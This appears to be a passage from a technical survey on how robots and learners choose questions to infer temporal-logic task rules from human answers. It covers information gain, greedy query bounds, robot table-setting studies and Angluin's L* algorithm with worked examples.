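People sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose first that the user gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whatever the question. The learner then hears "acceptable" with probability

b = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε,

and the information gain is h(b) − h(ε). The second term is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the learner knew the target. With an error rate of 10%, a question that splits the candidates evenly has a gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the learner needs nearly two such answers to learn as much as it would from one reliable answer.

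However, the ranking of questions stays the same. Since b − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(a − 0.5), mistakes shrink every probability's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, and they subtract the same h(ε) from every gain. If the user is equally likely to make a mistake on every question, the learner should ask the same next question as it would if the user made no mistakes, but give the answer less weight.

This no longer holds if some questions are harder than others. In {p,d} the pickup and the delivery happen within a single step, which a user watching an animation could easily misread. Suppose users get {p,d} wrong 20% of the time and {p};{p};{d} only 5% of the time, and all four formulas are equally likely. The gain is then 0.28 bits from {p,d} and 0.56 bits from {p};{p};{d}. The learner should ask about {p};{p};{d}, even though it splits the formulas less evenly, because users answer it more reliably.

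*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) bases its method for asking "easy questions" on this. Its robots show a person two or more movements and ask which is best, but the formula is the same. In one example, an autonomous car has to learn how fast its passenger wants to merge, and treats every speed between 20 and 30 mph as equally likely. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph would divide this range in half, but no passenger can tell which of the two they prefer.

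An earlier method, volume removal, favours questions to which every answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering two identical movements gets the best possible score under this method, although the answer gives no information about what the person wants. Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known exactly. For this question both are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

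Uncertainty sampling can have the same problem. If the learner allows for mistakes when it predicts answers, a trace so confusing that the user would answer at random has a predicted probability of exactly 0.5, so the learner will pick it first. Subtracting the second term solves this, but only if the learner has a reasonable estimate of how often people get each kind of question wrong. For temporal rules, that estimate must reflect which traces people find hard to judge. Without such an estimate, there is little reason to depart from the even split.

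### Counting the user's time

Questions also differ in how long they take. If a question about trace w takes time c(w), the learner can choose the trace with the highest gain per unit of time, I(w)/c(w). Suppose the time is proportional to the length of the trace, so that {p};{p};{d} takes three times as long as {}. If the candidates are equally likely and the user makes no mistakes, both traces gain 0.81 bits, but the longer one gains only 0.27 bits per step.

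Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost instead, choosing the question with the highest I − c. The two rules can favour different questions. Suppose a long question gains 1 bit and takes 20 seconds, and a short one gains 0.5 bits and takes 8 seconds. The short question has the better ratio, at 0.063 bits per second compared with 0.05. But if the learner subtracts 0.02 bits for each second, the long question scores higher, at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits compared with 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. Dividing makes sense when the learner will keep asking until it finds the formula, because the aim is then to gain the most information for the total time spent. Subtracting requires someone to decide how many bits a second of the user's time is worth.

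### How many questions are enough

There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so a learner needs at least log₂ N questions, rounded up, to tell N formulas apart in the worst case. That is 2 questions for four formulas and 20 for a million. This number is also enough if the learner can always find a trace that halves the remaining candidates.

Such traces don't always exist. Suppose the user wants exactly one delivery, at a particular step, and the learner has a candidate for each of N possible steps. A trace with one delivery satisfies only the candidate for that step, and any other trace satisfies none. Each "unacceptable" eliminates a single formula, so the worst case is N − 1 questions however the learner chooses them. If all steps are equally likely, the average is about N/2. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* gives a similar geometric example,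 with points on a circle and rules that label either all of them negative or all but one. Telling these rules apart can require the label of every point.

Between these extremes, the best plan depends on the candidates and on the traces that separate them. Finding a plan that needs the fewest questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Tiwari and colleagues prove this for the worst-case number of questions, and Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, prove it for the average. Learners therefore choose greedily, taking the question that looks best now without planning ahead.

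A greedy choice can be poor because it ignores how an answer affects the value of later questions. Dasgupta describes candidates that form several clusters, each easy to search by halving. The best plan may be to find the right cluster first, even if the questions that identify it look unpromising on their own.

He also proves a limit on the damage. Let Q* be the average number of questions that the best possible plan needs, and p_min the probability of the least likely candidate. Always taking the most even split by probability needs on average at most

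4 Q* ln(1/p_min)

questions. If all N candidates are equally likely, greedy splitting is thus at most 4 ln N times worse than the best plan. For short lists this says nothing useful. With the four delivery formulas, the bound comes to 11 questions, and any sequence of distinguishing questions ends after three. For a million equally likely candidates the factor is 55, which is still large but rules out anything like a million questions.

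Li and colleagues later tightened the bound for equally likely candidates to a factor of at most 6 log N / log Q*. For a million candidates and a best plan of 20 questions, the factor is about 28 instead of 55, and it falls to 12 if the best plan needs 1,000 questions. They also construct cases in which greedy splitting needs more questions than the best plan by a factor of this order, so no proof could improve the bound by much. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove a weaker bound, with a factor of (ln(1/p_min) + 1)², but their method also covers questions that take different amounts of effort.

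Greedy splitting can ask far more questions than necessary when the candidates' probabilities are very uneven. Dasgupta constructs lists of 2n + 1 candidates for which the best plan averages fewer than 3 questions and greedy splitting averages at least n/2. With 41 candidates, that means fewer than 3 questions against at least 10. The most likely candidate in these lists has a probability of 1/2, and the least likely only 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Golovin and Krause show that a simple precaution helps. If the learner raises every probability below 1/N² to that value before choosing its questions, where N is the number of candidates, it gets a bound that depends only on N.

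These guarantees apply to error-free answers. When some questions are noisier than others, greedy information gain is the more sensible rule, but Bıyık and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee for it.

### Estimating the split from a sample

Checking millions of candidates against every possible trace may keep the user waiting too long. A learner can instead sample the candidates and look for a question that splits the sample. Ji and colleagues tested this on 166 programming tasks, 16 on repairing Java bugs and 150 on manipulating text in spreadsheets. For each question, the system showed an input, and a simulated user always gave the correct output.

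A system that picked distinguishing questions at random needed 38.5% more questions on average than theirs for the repair tasks and 13.9% more for the text tasks. On the hardest 30% of tasks, the differences were 117% and 24.8%. With a sample of 20 programs, their system needed only 3.6% more questions than with a limit of 5,000 for the repair tasks, and 0.5% more for the text tasks. With a sample of two, where the system can only separate those two programs, the hardest repair tasks took 50% more questions.

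A small sample is enough partly because the entropy function is almost flat near its peak. A 60/40 split still gains 0.97 bits and a 70/30 split 0.88, so a learner loses little information if it mistakes one of these for an even split. It needs to avoid very lopsided questions, since a 95/5 split gains only 0.29 bits, but a sample of twenty formulas is usually enough to recognise them.

Ji and colleagues' percentages may not carry over to temporal rules, because their questions can have many different answers. A randomly chosen input may sort the candidate programs into a dozen groups, but a question about a trace has only two answers and so sorts formulas into at most two groups.

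### Roy and Huang's learner

Roy and Huang tested several ways of choosing questions on temporal formulas themselves. Their learner always has a current hypothesis, at first the smallest formula that fits the labelled traces. It compares the hypothesis with the other candidates, its rivals, one at a time:

1. If a rival is equivalent to the hypothesis, the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
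2. Otherwise it asks the user about a trace on which the two disagree.
3. It deletes every candidate that disagrees with the answer. If this eliminates the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
4. When it has no more questions about formulas up to the current size, it adds the next larger ones and continues.

The learner first chooses a rival, which determines the question. Roy and Huang tried four orders for choosing rivals. The first takes the smallest rivals first. The second and third measure how often each rival disagrees with the hypothesis on 200 random traces, and start with the rivals that disagree least or most, respectively. The fourth prefers rivals whose distinguishing trace splits all the remaining candidates most evenly.

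They ran the learner on 36 target formulas. For 20 of these, with sizes from 2 to 7, the traces were free, meaning any sequence of steps was allowed. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments: an office where a robot fetches coffee and mail, a taxi that carries a passenger, and two layouts of a grid in which a robot needs a key to open a door. In these environments, the learner could ask only about feasible traces. The simulated teacher was a program with access to the target formula, and it answered every question correctly. They ran the learner five times on each target, and each run began with the teacher labelling ten random traces.

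When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 100 runs on free traces. In all 80 runs in environments, it found one that agreed with the target on every feasible trace. When it took the smallest rivals first, it used an average of 16.2 labelled traces for free traces and 12.5 in environments, which is 6.2 and 2.5 more than the initial ten. The 2.5 is probably a little low, because some runs in environments used only five labelled traces in total, so their initial ten must have included repeats that weren't counted. For a person, the totals matter more than the differences, because someone has to label the initial traces too.

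The learner needed more answers for larger targets. The average rose from 10.6 for free targets of size 2 to 20.9 for those of size 7, where individual runs took between 13 and 32. The learner generated 3.9 million formulas at size 7, and reducing a list of that length to one formula by perfect halving would take 22 questions. Its average was close to that, although many of the formulas were equivalent and did not need separating. In general, the learner is guaranteed to need at most one question fewer than the number of inequivalent formulas, but it needed far fewer than that in these runs.

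In the delivery task, which is typical, the learner started from two labelled traces, an accepted {p};{d} and a rejected {p,d}, and needed 20 answers in all to arrive at D. Two questions are enough when there are four candidates, but the enumeration produces many more candidates than that.

### Why the order of rivals matters only with a shortlist

Roy and Huang also tested a version with a shortlist, which compares the hypothesis with only the first three rivals in the order and stops refining if none of them leads to a question. The table gives the average number of labelled traces with full comparison, and the number of runs that identified the target with the shortlist.

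| Order of rivals | Free: labelled traces, full comparison | Free: successes out of 100, shortlist | Environments: labelled traces, full comparison | Environments: successes out of 80, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 16.2 | 92 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Closest first | 15.9 | 64 | 12.2 | 40 |
| Farthest first | 16.1 | 100 | 12.5 | 41 |
| Most even split | 15.7 | 100 | 12.4 | 64 |

With full comparison, the order changed the number of answers by at most 3%, which is surprising given the large differences that Mendoza and colleagues found with ARTEMIS. One likely reason is that ten random traces had already eliminated most of the candidates, so a better order could save only a few questions. Another is that even the split order considers only traces that separate the current hypothesis from some rival, so it may miss a trace that splits the candidates more evenly.

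With the shortlist, the order of the candidates decided whether the learner succeeded at all. Taking the closest rivals first targets the formulas most easily confused with the hypothesis, but the closest of all are equivalent to it and can fill the shortlist. Suppose the hypothesis is C, G(p → X F d), and the target is D. The candidates also include G(p → F X d), G(¬p ∨ X F d) and G(¬p ∨ F X d), which are all equivalent to C. If these three fill the shortlist, the learner finds no distinguishing trace, stops, and returns C without ever comparing it with D. Every failed run in the experiment ended this way, with three shortlisted rivals that led to no question and others outside the shortlist that would have led to one.

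In environments, the problem affected every order, because many formulas that differ on free traces agree on all feasible ones. In the taxi environment, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the taxi eventually carries the passenger and later delivers them" are interchangeable, since no delivery can happen without a pickup. With full comparison, the learner discarded about 300 such rivals per run, against 12 to 20 on free traces. The split order did best with a shortlist because it puts rivals that have no short distinguishing trace last.

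Comparing every rival is safer and adds few questions for the user, at most 2.5 on average for free traces and between 1.8 and 3.8 in environments. The version with the shortlist had wrongly skipped these questions. The extra comparisons need only computation, and the average running time was nearly the same for both versions.

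## Having a robot act out the behaviour it is unsure of

A program acting as the teacher can read any trace, but a person needs to see the behaviour performed. To show a trace, the robot must find actions that produce it with the objects and gripper it has. Shah and colleagues treat this as a planning problem. Their system works out which outcome it is least sure about and learns how to reach it. The robot then performs the behaviour for the user, who judges it as a whole.

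### Two demonstrations and a belief

The user first demonstrates the task twice. Every candidate formula is a conjunction of clauses, which come in three kinds: a condition that must hold throughout (G ¬Fork), something that must happen eventually (F Bowl), and an order between two events (¬Bowl U Plate). Fork, Bowl and Plate each mean that the named object is in its correct place on the table.

The learner weighs the candidates using a likelihood based on the number of clauses in each formula, which is cruder than counting the traces the formula accepts. It assumes that an arbitrary behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, and so satisfies all N clauses of a formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. A demonstration that satisfies all N clauses therefore multiplies the formula's weight by 2ᴺ. A formula that contradicts a demonstration keeps only a tiny weight, ε.

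The user's verdicts on the robot's own behaviour enter the same calculation. An "acceptable" verdict counts exactly like a demonstration. An "unacceptable" verdict eliminates the formulas that accept the behaviour and multiplies the weight of each remaining formula by 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), where N is the number of clauses in the formula. This factor is 4/3 for two clauses and 8/7 for three, so a rejection barely changes the relative weights of the remaining formulas.

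### One state machine for all the candidates

Roy and Huang's learner progresses two formulas at a time. Shah and colleagues progress all the formulas in the belief together, so each state of their machine lists what remains of each formula. The machine reaches an end state when every entry is "true", "false" or a formula that can only be broken from then on, such as G ¬Fork. This last kind of formula counts as satisfied because the robot can stop there.

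Each end state has a reward

R = Σ P(φ) r(φ),

where r(φ) is 1 if the behaviour satisfied φ and −1 if it violated φ. The probability that the user will find the behaviour acceptable is (1 + R)/2, so even odds correspond to R = 0. Following uncertainty sampling, the learner picks the end state whose R is nearest to 0.

In the paper's example the robot has a plate, a bowl and a fork, and the belief contains two formulas:

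- φ₁ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), with probability 0.3. The robot never places the fork, and it places the plate before the bowl.
- φ₂ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, with probability 0.7. The robot never places the fork and eventually places the bowl, with or without the plate.

φ₁ is φ₂ with one more clause, so every behaviour that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂. Shah and colleagues write this the wrong way round, though the rest of their example relies on the correct direction. The table shows how the two formulas progress.

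| The robot has placed | φ₁ becomes | φ₂ becomes | R | Chance of "acceptable" | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | φ₁ | φ₂ | not an end state | – | 0 |
| the plate | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl | not an end state | – | −1 |
| the plate, then the bowl | G ¬Fork | G ¬Fork | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| the bowl, without the plate | false | G ¬Fork | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| the fork, at any point | false | false | −1 | 0 | −1 |

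Both formulas reject any behaviour that includes the fork, and both accept the plate followed by the bowl, so the learner would gain no information from a verdict on either. Placing the bowl on a bare table violates φ₁ and satisfies φ₂. Its R is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, the nearest to 0, and the learner gains 0.88 bits by asking about it.

To get the robot to the chosen end state, the learner replaces the rewards with those in the last column: 1 for the chosen state, 0 for any state on a path to it, and −1 for every other state. It then pairs each list of formulas with the state of the table, because the robot's actions change the table directly and change the formulas only by changing the table. This gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the learner solves with tabular Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. In the example, the robot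 loses reward if it touches the plate or the fork first, so the policy is to place the bowl and stop.

In a longer task, many behaviours may lead to the same end state. All of them test the same formulas, so the robot can use whichever one it is able to perform.

One verdict is enough to decide between φ₁ and φ₂. If the user accepts the lone bowl, the probability of φ₁ drops to almost zero; if the user rejects it, the probability of φ₂ does instead, and the robot will place the plate first from then on.

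When nobody is available to answer, the robot heads for the end state with the highest R. In the example, it places the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas. The question is still useful because a robot that had settled on φ₁ would leave the bowl off the table whenever the plate was missing, a needless restriction if the user wanted φ₂.

### Confident and wrong: learning from demonstrations alone

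Shah and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with up to five waypoints to visit and five threats. The target formula determined the orders in which the waypoints could be visited. Each run began with two demonstrations that satisfied the target. In the active condition, the learner then asked one to six questions of the kind just described. In the random condition, it asked about the same number of behaviours made up of random actions, and in the batch condition, it received the same number of extra demonstrations. The team ran 200 simulations for each number of questions, with a new target each time, and a program answered the questions.

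At the end of each run, they measured the entropy of the belief and its similarity to the target. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number of distinct clauses across the two. For example, the similarity of φ₁ and φ₂ is 2/3. The similarity of a belief to the target is the average similarity of its formulas to the target, weighted by their probabilities.

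Random behaviours reduced the entropy most slowly, and the table-setting example suggests why. A robot that picks its first object at random has a one in three chance of starting with the bowl, and may still make the question uninformative by adding the fork. Active questions and extra demonstrations reduced the entropy by similar amounts, so the learner was about equally confident after each. However, the batch learner was often confident in the wrong formulas. The active condition had the highest median similarity to the target, and its lead grew with the number of questions.

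The doubling rule explains how this can happen. Suppose the user wants φ₂ but always places the plate before the bowl, out of habit. Each demonstration satisfies all three clauses of φ₁ and both clauses of φ₂, so it doubles the odds of φ₁. Starting from 0.3, the probability of φ₁ rises to 0.46 after one demonstration, 0.63 after two and 0.93 after five. The learner becomes more certain, with entropy falling from 0.88 to 0.36 bits, but the similarity to the target falls from 0.90 to 0.69. Shah and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their batch results, and compare it to confirmation bias. The learner takes the lack of variety in the demonstrations as evidence of a rule. Acting out the lone bowl corrects this, because it shows the user a behaviour they would not have thought to demonstrate.

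Enough varied demonstrations can also work, but they may take a lot of effort. In *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, Shah and Shah describe an earlier experiment in which people set a dinner table. The true formula ranked in the learner's top five after 30 demonstrations and first after all 71. Shah and Shah also tried a simpler way of generating questions, which modified only the most likely formula. In 200 simulated trials, it left the learner less certain than the active method did, presumably because it ignored the other formulas in the belief.

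### Twenty-seven people and a dinner table

Shah and colleagues then had people teach a robot arm to move a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife from one table to another. They recruited 18 people for in-person sessions, three of which ended early because the robot's hardware failed. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped in-person studies, they recruited 12 more, who gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely and watched it over a video call.

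Each participant taught the robot one of two tasks. In the first, all five objects had to be on the table, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order. All 15 in-person participants and six of the remote participants taught this task. The other six remote participants taught a task in which the dinner plate and then the bowl were required, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three behaviours that the robot chose. The robot then performed the task three times as a test.

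None of the test runs produced a wrong table setting, and 11 of the 27 participants had previous experience with robots. The inferred formulas were less accurate:

| Task | Participants | Exact formula ranked first | Top formula wrong by one clause | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five objects | 21 | 14 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Some objects optional or forbidden | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

Over both tasks the median similarity was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.94.

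The robot could set the table correctly with a wrong formula because of how it plans. It chooses behaviour that satisfies as much of its belief as possible, and a needlessly strict rule still leads to an acceptable table. If it had wrongly concluded that the fork was required, it would place the fork every time, so test runs with the fork available would not reveal the mistake. Testers would have to remove the fork and see whether the robot still finished the job.

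Optional objects are hard to learn for the same reason. If both demonstrations include the fork, the learner needs a question to find out whether the user would also accept a table without it. When each of five objects may be required, optional or forbidden, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations even ignoring order. Three verdicts can separate at most eight formulas, so the learner has to rely on the demonstrations and the prior to narrow the candidates further.

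The study shows that people can teach a real robot this way with very little input. Every participant used the active method, so the study doesn't show whether the robot's questions work better with people than extra demonstrations do. The two were compared only in simulation.

### What the method assumes

The three kinds of clause suit table setting but cannot express many ordinary rules. Rule C from the delivery example, "Whenever the robot picks something up, it delivers it later", is not a conjunction of such clauses, and neither is B or D. These rules also do not fit the machine's definition of an end state. A delivery satisfies C, but the next pickup requires another delivery, so C never becomes permanently true or turns into a formula that can only be broken. On finite traces, a learner could avoid the end-state problem by letting the robot declare that it has finished and evaluating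 each formula at that point.

The learner also assumes every verdict is correct. If a user who wants φ₂ rejects the lone bowl by mistake, φ₂ loses nearly all its probability, and the robot will always place the plate first. The system also needs a function that correctly converts what the robot senses into propositions such as "the bowl is in its place", and Shah and colleagues supply that function in advance.

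The learner chooses the end state from the formulas alone and only then plans actions to reach it. If the fork is out of reach, an end state that requires the fork may still have the best odds, and the robot will then fail to produce the behaviour it was meant to ask about. Roy and Huang avoid this by searching the environment and the formulas together. The same change would be simple here, since the learner could consider only end states that the robot can reach.

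A task with five objects is also small. Recording whether each one is in place takes 2⁵ = 32 table states, and each further object doubles that number. The learner must then combine these states with those of the formula machine. The simulation had up to ten targets. A task with continuous positions or dozens of objects would need an approximate method instead of a table of values.

Acting out a behaviour also takes time and effort, because the robot has to complete it and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. The team recorded each verdict only once the robot had finished, so a participant who saw a mistake at the first object still had to watch the rest. The method deliberately seeks out behaviour that the user is about as likely to reject as to accept. This is harmless with a bowl on a bare table, but a car should not risk driving through a crossing to learn whether its passenger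 finds that acceptable.

Users may also misread what they see. If a user has demonstrated the task twice with the plate first, a robot that then puts the bowl on a bare table seems to have learned nothing. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) addresses this problem for robots that learn reward functions. In two in-person studies with a robot arm, it compares questions chosen only to inform the robot with questions that also show the user what the robot has learned.

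### Showing the behaviour without carrying it out

A simulation avoids most of these problems. In LtlTalk the robot exists only on the screen, and the solver takes less than a second on average to generate a distinguishing example. The solver can also invent the objects it needs, such as the green triangle in the red-item example, which a real robot would have to find. Gavran and colleagues also tried preparing the distinguishing worlds in advance, so the user would not have to wait between questions. The average wait for the first candidates rose to 70 seconds, and ten runs hit the solver's two-minute limit, so they went back to generating each question when it was needed.

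LtlTalk's designers wrote exact rules for its blocks world. Where no such rules exist, a program can learn a simulator from recorded behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a system that learns such a simulator and then uses it to learn a reward function. ReQueST constructs imaginary behaviours and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, so the user can judge a crash without one having to happen. In a navigation task with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

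ReQueST balances how informative a behaviour is against how realistic it is. Maximising information alone can produce sequences that a person cannot make sense of, so ReQueST penalises behaviours that are unlikely under its model of the environment. Some of its questions also show behaviour to which the current reward model gives a high score, to catch cases where the model is wrong despite having low uncertainty. A learner of temporal formulas could use the same idea to detect that the target formula is missing from its list of candidates.

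*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a first-person 3D world, with human contractors providing all the data. The agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained with standard reinforcement learning, so people can evidently give useful judgements about behaviour in a learned simulator. But ReQueST's reward is Markovian, so on its own it cannot represent a rule about the order of events.

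In a pilot study reported in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) also showed people simulations, in this case of drives past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The traffic rules, written in STL, were fixed in advance. People's answers changed only the weights given to parts of the rules, so no answer could teach the car to break a rule.

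Video of a real robot is a simpler substitute. The remote half of the table-setting study offers some support for it, since those 12 participants also taught the robot well enough that it never set the table wrongly in the tests. With video the user doesn't have to travel, but a robot still has to carry out the behaviour for the camera.

### Later work on temporal tasks

Robots still rarely act out questions about temporal rules. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists two main ways to obtain a specification: explicit input, including natural language, and learning from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (Shah, 2021) extends the table-setting system so that the robot can also choose to request another demonstration when that would be more useful than a verdict.

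*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that does not need propositions to be defined in advance. The method learns a reward machine, an automaton whose states are the stages of a task, by observing how an expert acts after different histories. If the expert goes from the same place to the office after one history and to the kitchen after another, the two histories must have led to different stages. A SAT solver then searches for an automaton, and a grouping of the environment's states into events, under which the two histories in every such pair lead to different stages.

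The learner extends the histories one step at a time and queries the expert's behaviour after each step. Shehab and colleagues prove that it never needs histories longer than the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of stages. For a grid of 25 cells and at most three stages, that is 225 steps. Their learner requires the probability that the expert takes each action after each history. It can estimate these probabilities from many recorded runs, but that would take far more data than a person supplies by accepting or rejecting a few performances.

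## Learning from a teacher without a list of candidates: Angluin's method

Most of the learners described so far start with candidate formulas and use the answers to eliminate them. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that needs no candidates and builds a DFA directly from the teacher's answers. Every LTLf formula has a DFA, so L* can learn any rule that LTLf can express. The teacher must answer both membership and equivalence queries.

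### The observation table

An automaton has to remember only what can affect a later verdict about the past. Under rule B, G(p → F d), the beginnings {p} and {p};{} can share a state, because whatever the robot does next, the verdict on the whole trace is the same for both. The beginnings {} and {p} need different states, because a robot that stops after {} has kept the rule and one that stops after {p} has broken it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest DFA for a rule has exactly one state for each group of beginnings that get the same verdict under every continuation.

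L* looks for these groups with an observation table. Each row belongs to a beginning and each column to an ending, and the cell contains 1 if the teacher accepts the beginning followed by the ending, and 0 otherwise. The top part of the table contains a set U of beginnings that represent states. The lower part contains each member of U extended by every possible step. At first the empty trace is the only member of U and the only ending. L* fills the cells by asking membership queries and then checks two conditions:

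- **Closedness.** For every u in U and every step a, the row of u;a equals the row of some member of U. If it does not, u;a leads to a state that U does not yet represent, so L* adds u;a to U.
- **Consistency.** If u₁ and u₂ in U have the same row, then u₁;a and u₂;a have the same row for every step a. If they do not, some ending v separates u₁;a from u₂;a, so L* adds a;v as a new column, which separates u₁ from u₂.

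A table that meets both conditions defines an automaton. Its states are the distinct rows in the top part, and it starts in the row of the empty trace. From the row of u, a step a leads to the row of u;a. A state accepts if its cell for the empty ending contains 1. L* presents this automaton to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to U, fills in the new cells and checks the conditions again.

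Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, implemented L* and proved its properties in the proof checker Lean. If some DFA describes the target and every counterexample is genuine, the program finishes, and its automaton is no larger than the smallest one for the target. If the teacher also confirms only correct automata, the program's automaton matches the target exactly.

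### Nine questions for rule B

With two propositions there are four possible steps: {}, {p}, {d} and {p,d}. Suppose the target is B. L* asks first about the empty trace, in which nothing can go wrong, and then about the four one-step traces. The teacher rejects only {p}. No row in the top part contains a 0 yet, so the table is not closed. L* adds {p} to U and asks about its four extensions, which gives this table:

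| Beginning | Part of the table | Acceptable if the robot stops there |
|---|---|---|
| empty trace | top | 1 |
| {p} | top | 0 |
| {} | lower | 1 |
| {d} | lower | 1 |
| {p,d} | lower | 1 |
| {p};{} | lower | 0 |
| {p};{p} | lower | 0 |
| {p};{d} | lower | 1 |
| {p};{p,d} | lower | 1 |

Both kinds of row now appear in the top part, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, since the two top rows differ. The automaton has one state for "no delivery pending" and one for "delivery pending". Only {p} leads from the first to the second, and {d} and {p,d} lead back. The teacher confirms that this automaton is correct for B.

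L* used nine membership queries and one equivalence query. Two questions were enough to choose among A, B, C and D because we assumed that the target was one of those four formulas. L* assumes only that some DFA describes the target. Over four possible steps, automata with at most two states can express 482 different rules. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 256 rules, so any method that had to cover all 482 would need at least nine questions in the worst case. The extra questions also allow L* to find B even when the list of candidates omits it.

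Some of the 482 rules have no LTLf formula. For example, an automaton with only two states can represent "The robot makes an even number of pickups", but LTLf cannot express it. This does no harm when training a robot, since the training uses the automaton, but a user who wants to read the rule afterwards may wish there were a formula.

### A counterexample adds a state

If the user wants D, G(p → X(¬p U d)), L* asks the same nine questions, but two answers change because the teacher now rejects {p,d} and {p};{p,d}. The table is again closed and consistent, but the automaton built from it is the one for C, which allows two pickups for a single delivery. The teacher has to notice this error and return a counterexample, such as {p};{p};{d}.

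L* adds {p};{p} and {p};{p};{d} to U and asks seven more questions to fill in the table. It then finds an inconsistency. The beginnings {p} and {p};{p} have the same row, because stopping after either is unacceptable. But a delivery makes {p} acceptable and does not rescue {p};{p}. L* therefore adds {d} as a second column, which takes 13 more questions. The top part of the table becomes:

| Beginning | Then nothing | Then {d} |
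|---|---|---|
| empty trace | 1 | 1 |
| {p} | 0 | 1 |
| {p};{p} | 0 | 0 |
| {p};{p};{d} | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct rows give the three-state automaton for D. In all, L* has used 29 membership queries and two equivalence queries. Fifteen of the 29 traces begin with two pickups in a row, which D rejects regardless of what follows. A person would probably point this out after the second or third such trace, but L* cannot use that explanation and needs a separate query for each trace.

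The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a more efficient variant, which looks for the point in the counterexample where the proposed automaton makes its mistake. C's automaton treats {p};{p} as {p}. Replacing {p};{p} with {p} turns the rejected trace {p};{p};{d} into the accepted trace {p};{d}, so the two beginnings cannot share a state, and the ending {d} distinguishes them. The variant adds only {p};{p} to U and {d} to the columns, and reaches D after 22 membership queries.

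That is close to the 20 answers that Roy and Huang's learner needed for the same target, starting from an enumerated list. With only two propositions, the equivalence queries are a bigger objection to L* than the number of membership queries, since Roy and Huang's learner asks no equivalence queries.

### The bound on the number of queries

L* became the standard method because the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. The Oxford notes prove this for their variant. Let m be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, n the length of the longest counterexample, and |Σ| the number of possible steps.

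1. All beginnings in U have different rows, and beginnings with different rows need different states. U therefore never has more than m members.
2. Each counterexample adds at least one member to U, so the learner asks at most m equivalence queries.
3. The table has at most m(1 + |Σ|) rows and m columns, which makes m²(1 + |Σ|) cells.
4. Binary search finds the point where a hypothesis goes wrong in about log₂ n queries per counterexample.

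The total number of membership queries is therefore at most about

m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n.

For D, where m = 3, |Σ| = 4 and n = 3, this comes to about 50, while the variant needs 22.

The bound depends on the size of the automaton, which can be far larger than the formula. "The tenth step from the end is a pickup" can be written as a formula of about fifteen symbols, but its smallest DFA has 1,024 states because the states must record which of the last ten steps were pickups. A learner that searches for short formulas could find this rule much sooner.

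### Why L* suits people badly

With k propositions there are 2ᵏ possible steps, and L* needs 1 + 2 × 2ᵏ membership queries before it can propose the automaton for B. That is 9 queries for two propositions, 65 for five and 2,049 for ten. The added propositions are irrelevant to B, but L* can establish this only by asking about every combination. In the table-setting task, five objects would mean 65 questions for a rule this simple, whereas each participant in that study judged three behaviours. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) develops a symbolic version of L* that reduces the number of queries by handling groups of steps together, though the learner still has to discover which steps belong in each group.

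Many of the questions are also strange. The first asks whether it is acceptable for the robot to produce no trace at all. For a robot with a single gripper that performs one action per step, at least three of the nine traces for B are impossible: {p,d}, {p};{p} and {p};{p,d}. The learner could mark impossible traces as unacceptable without asking, but it would then learn the rule and the robot's physical limits as one automaton, which for B has three states instead of two.

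The equivalence query is the hardest part. Even the automaton for C has two states and eight transitions. Few people could check an automaton with a dozen states, let alone construct a counterexample.

These problems don't matter much when the teacher is a machine. Mascherbauer and Aichernig mention learned models that revealed security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, which secures remote logins. In this setting, a membership query means sending a sequence of messages to the program and recording its response. This can be repeated without fatigue, and it works even when the sequence is pointless.

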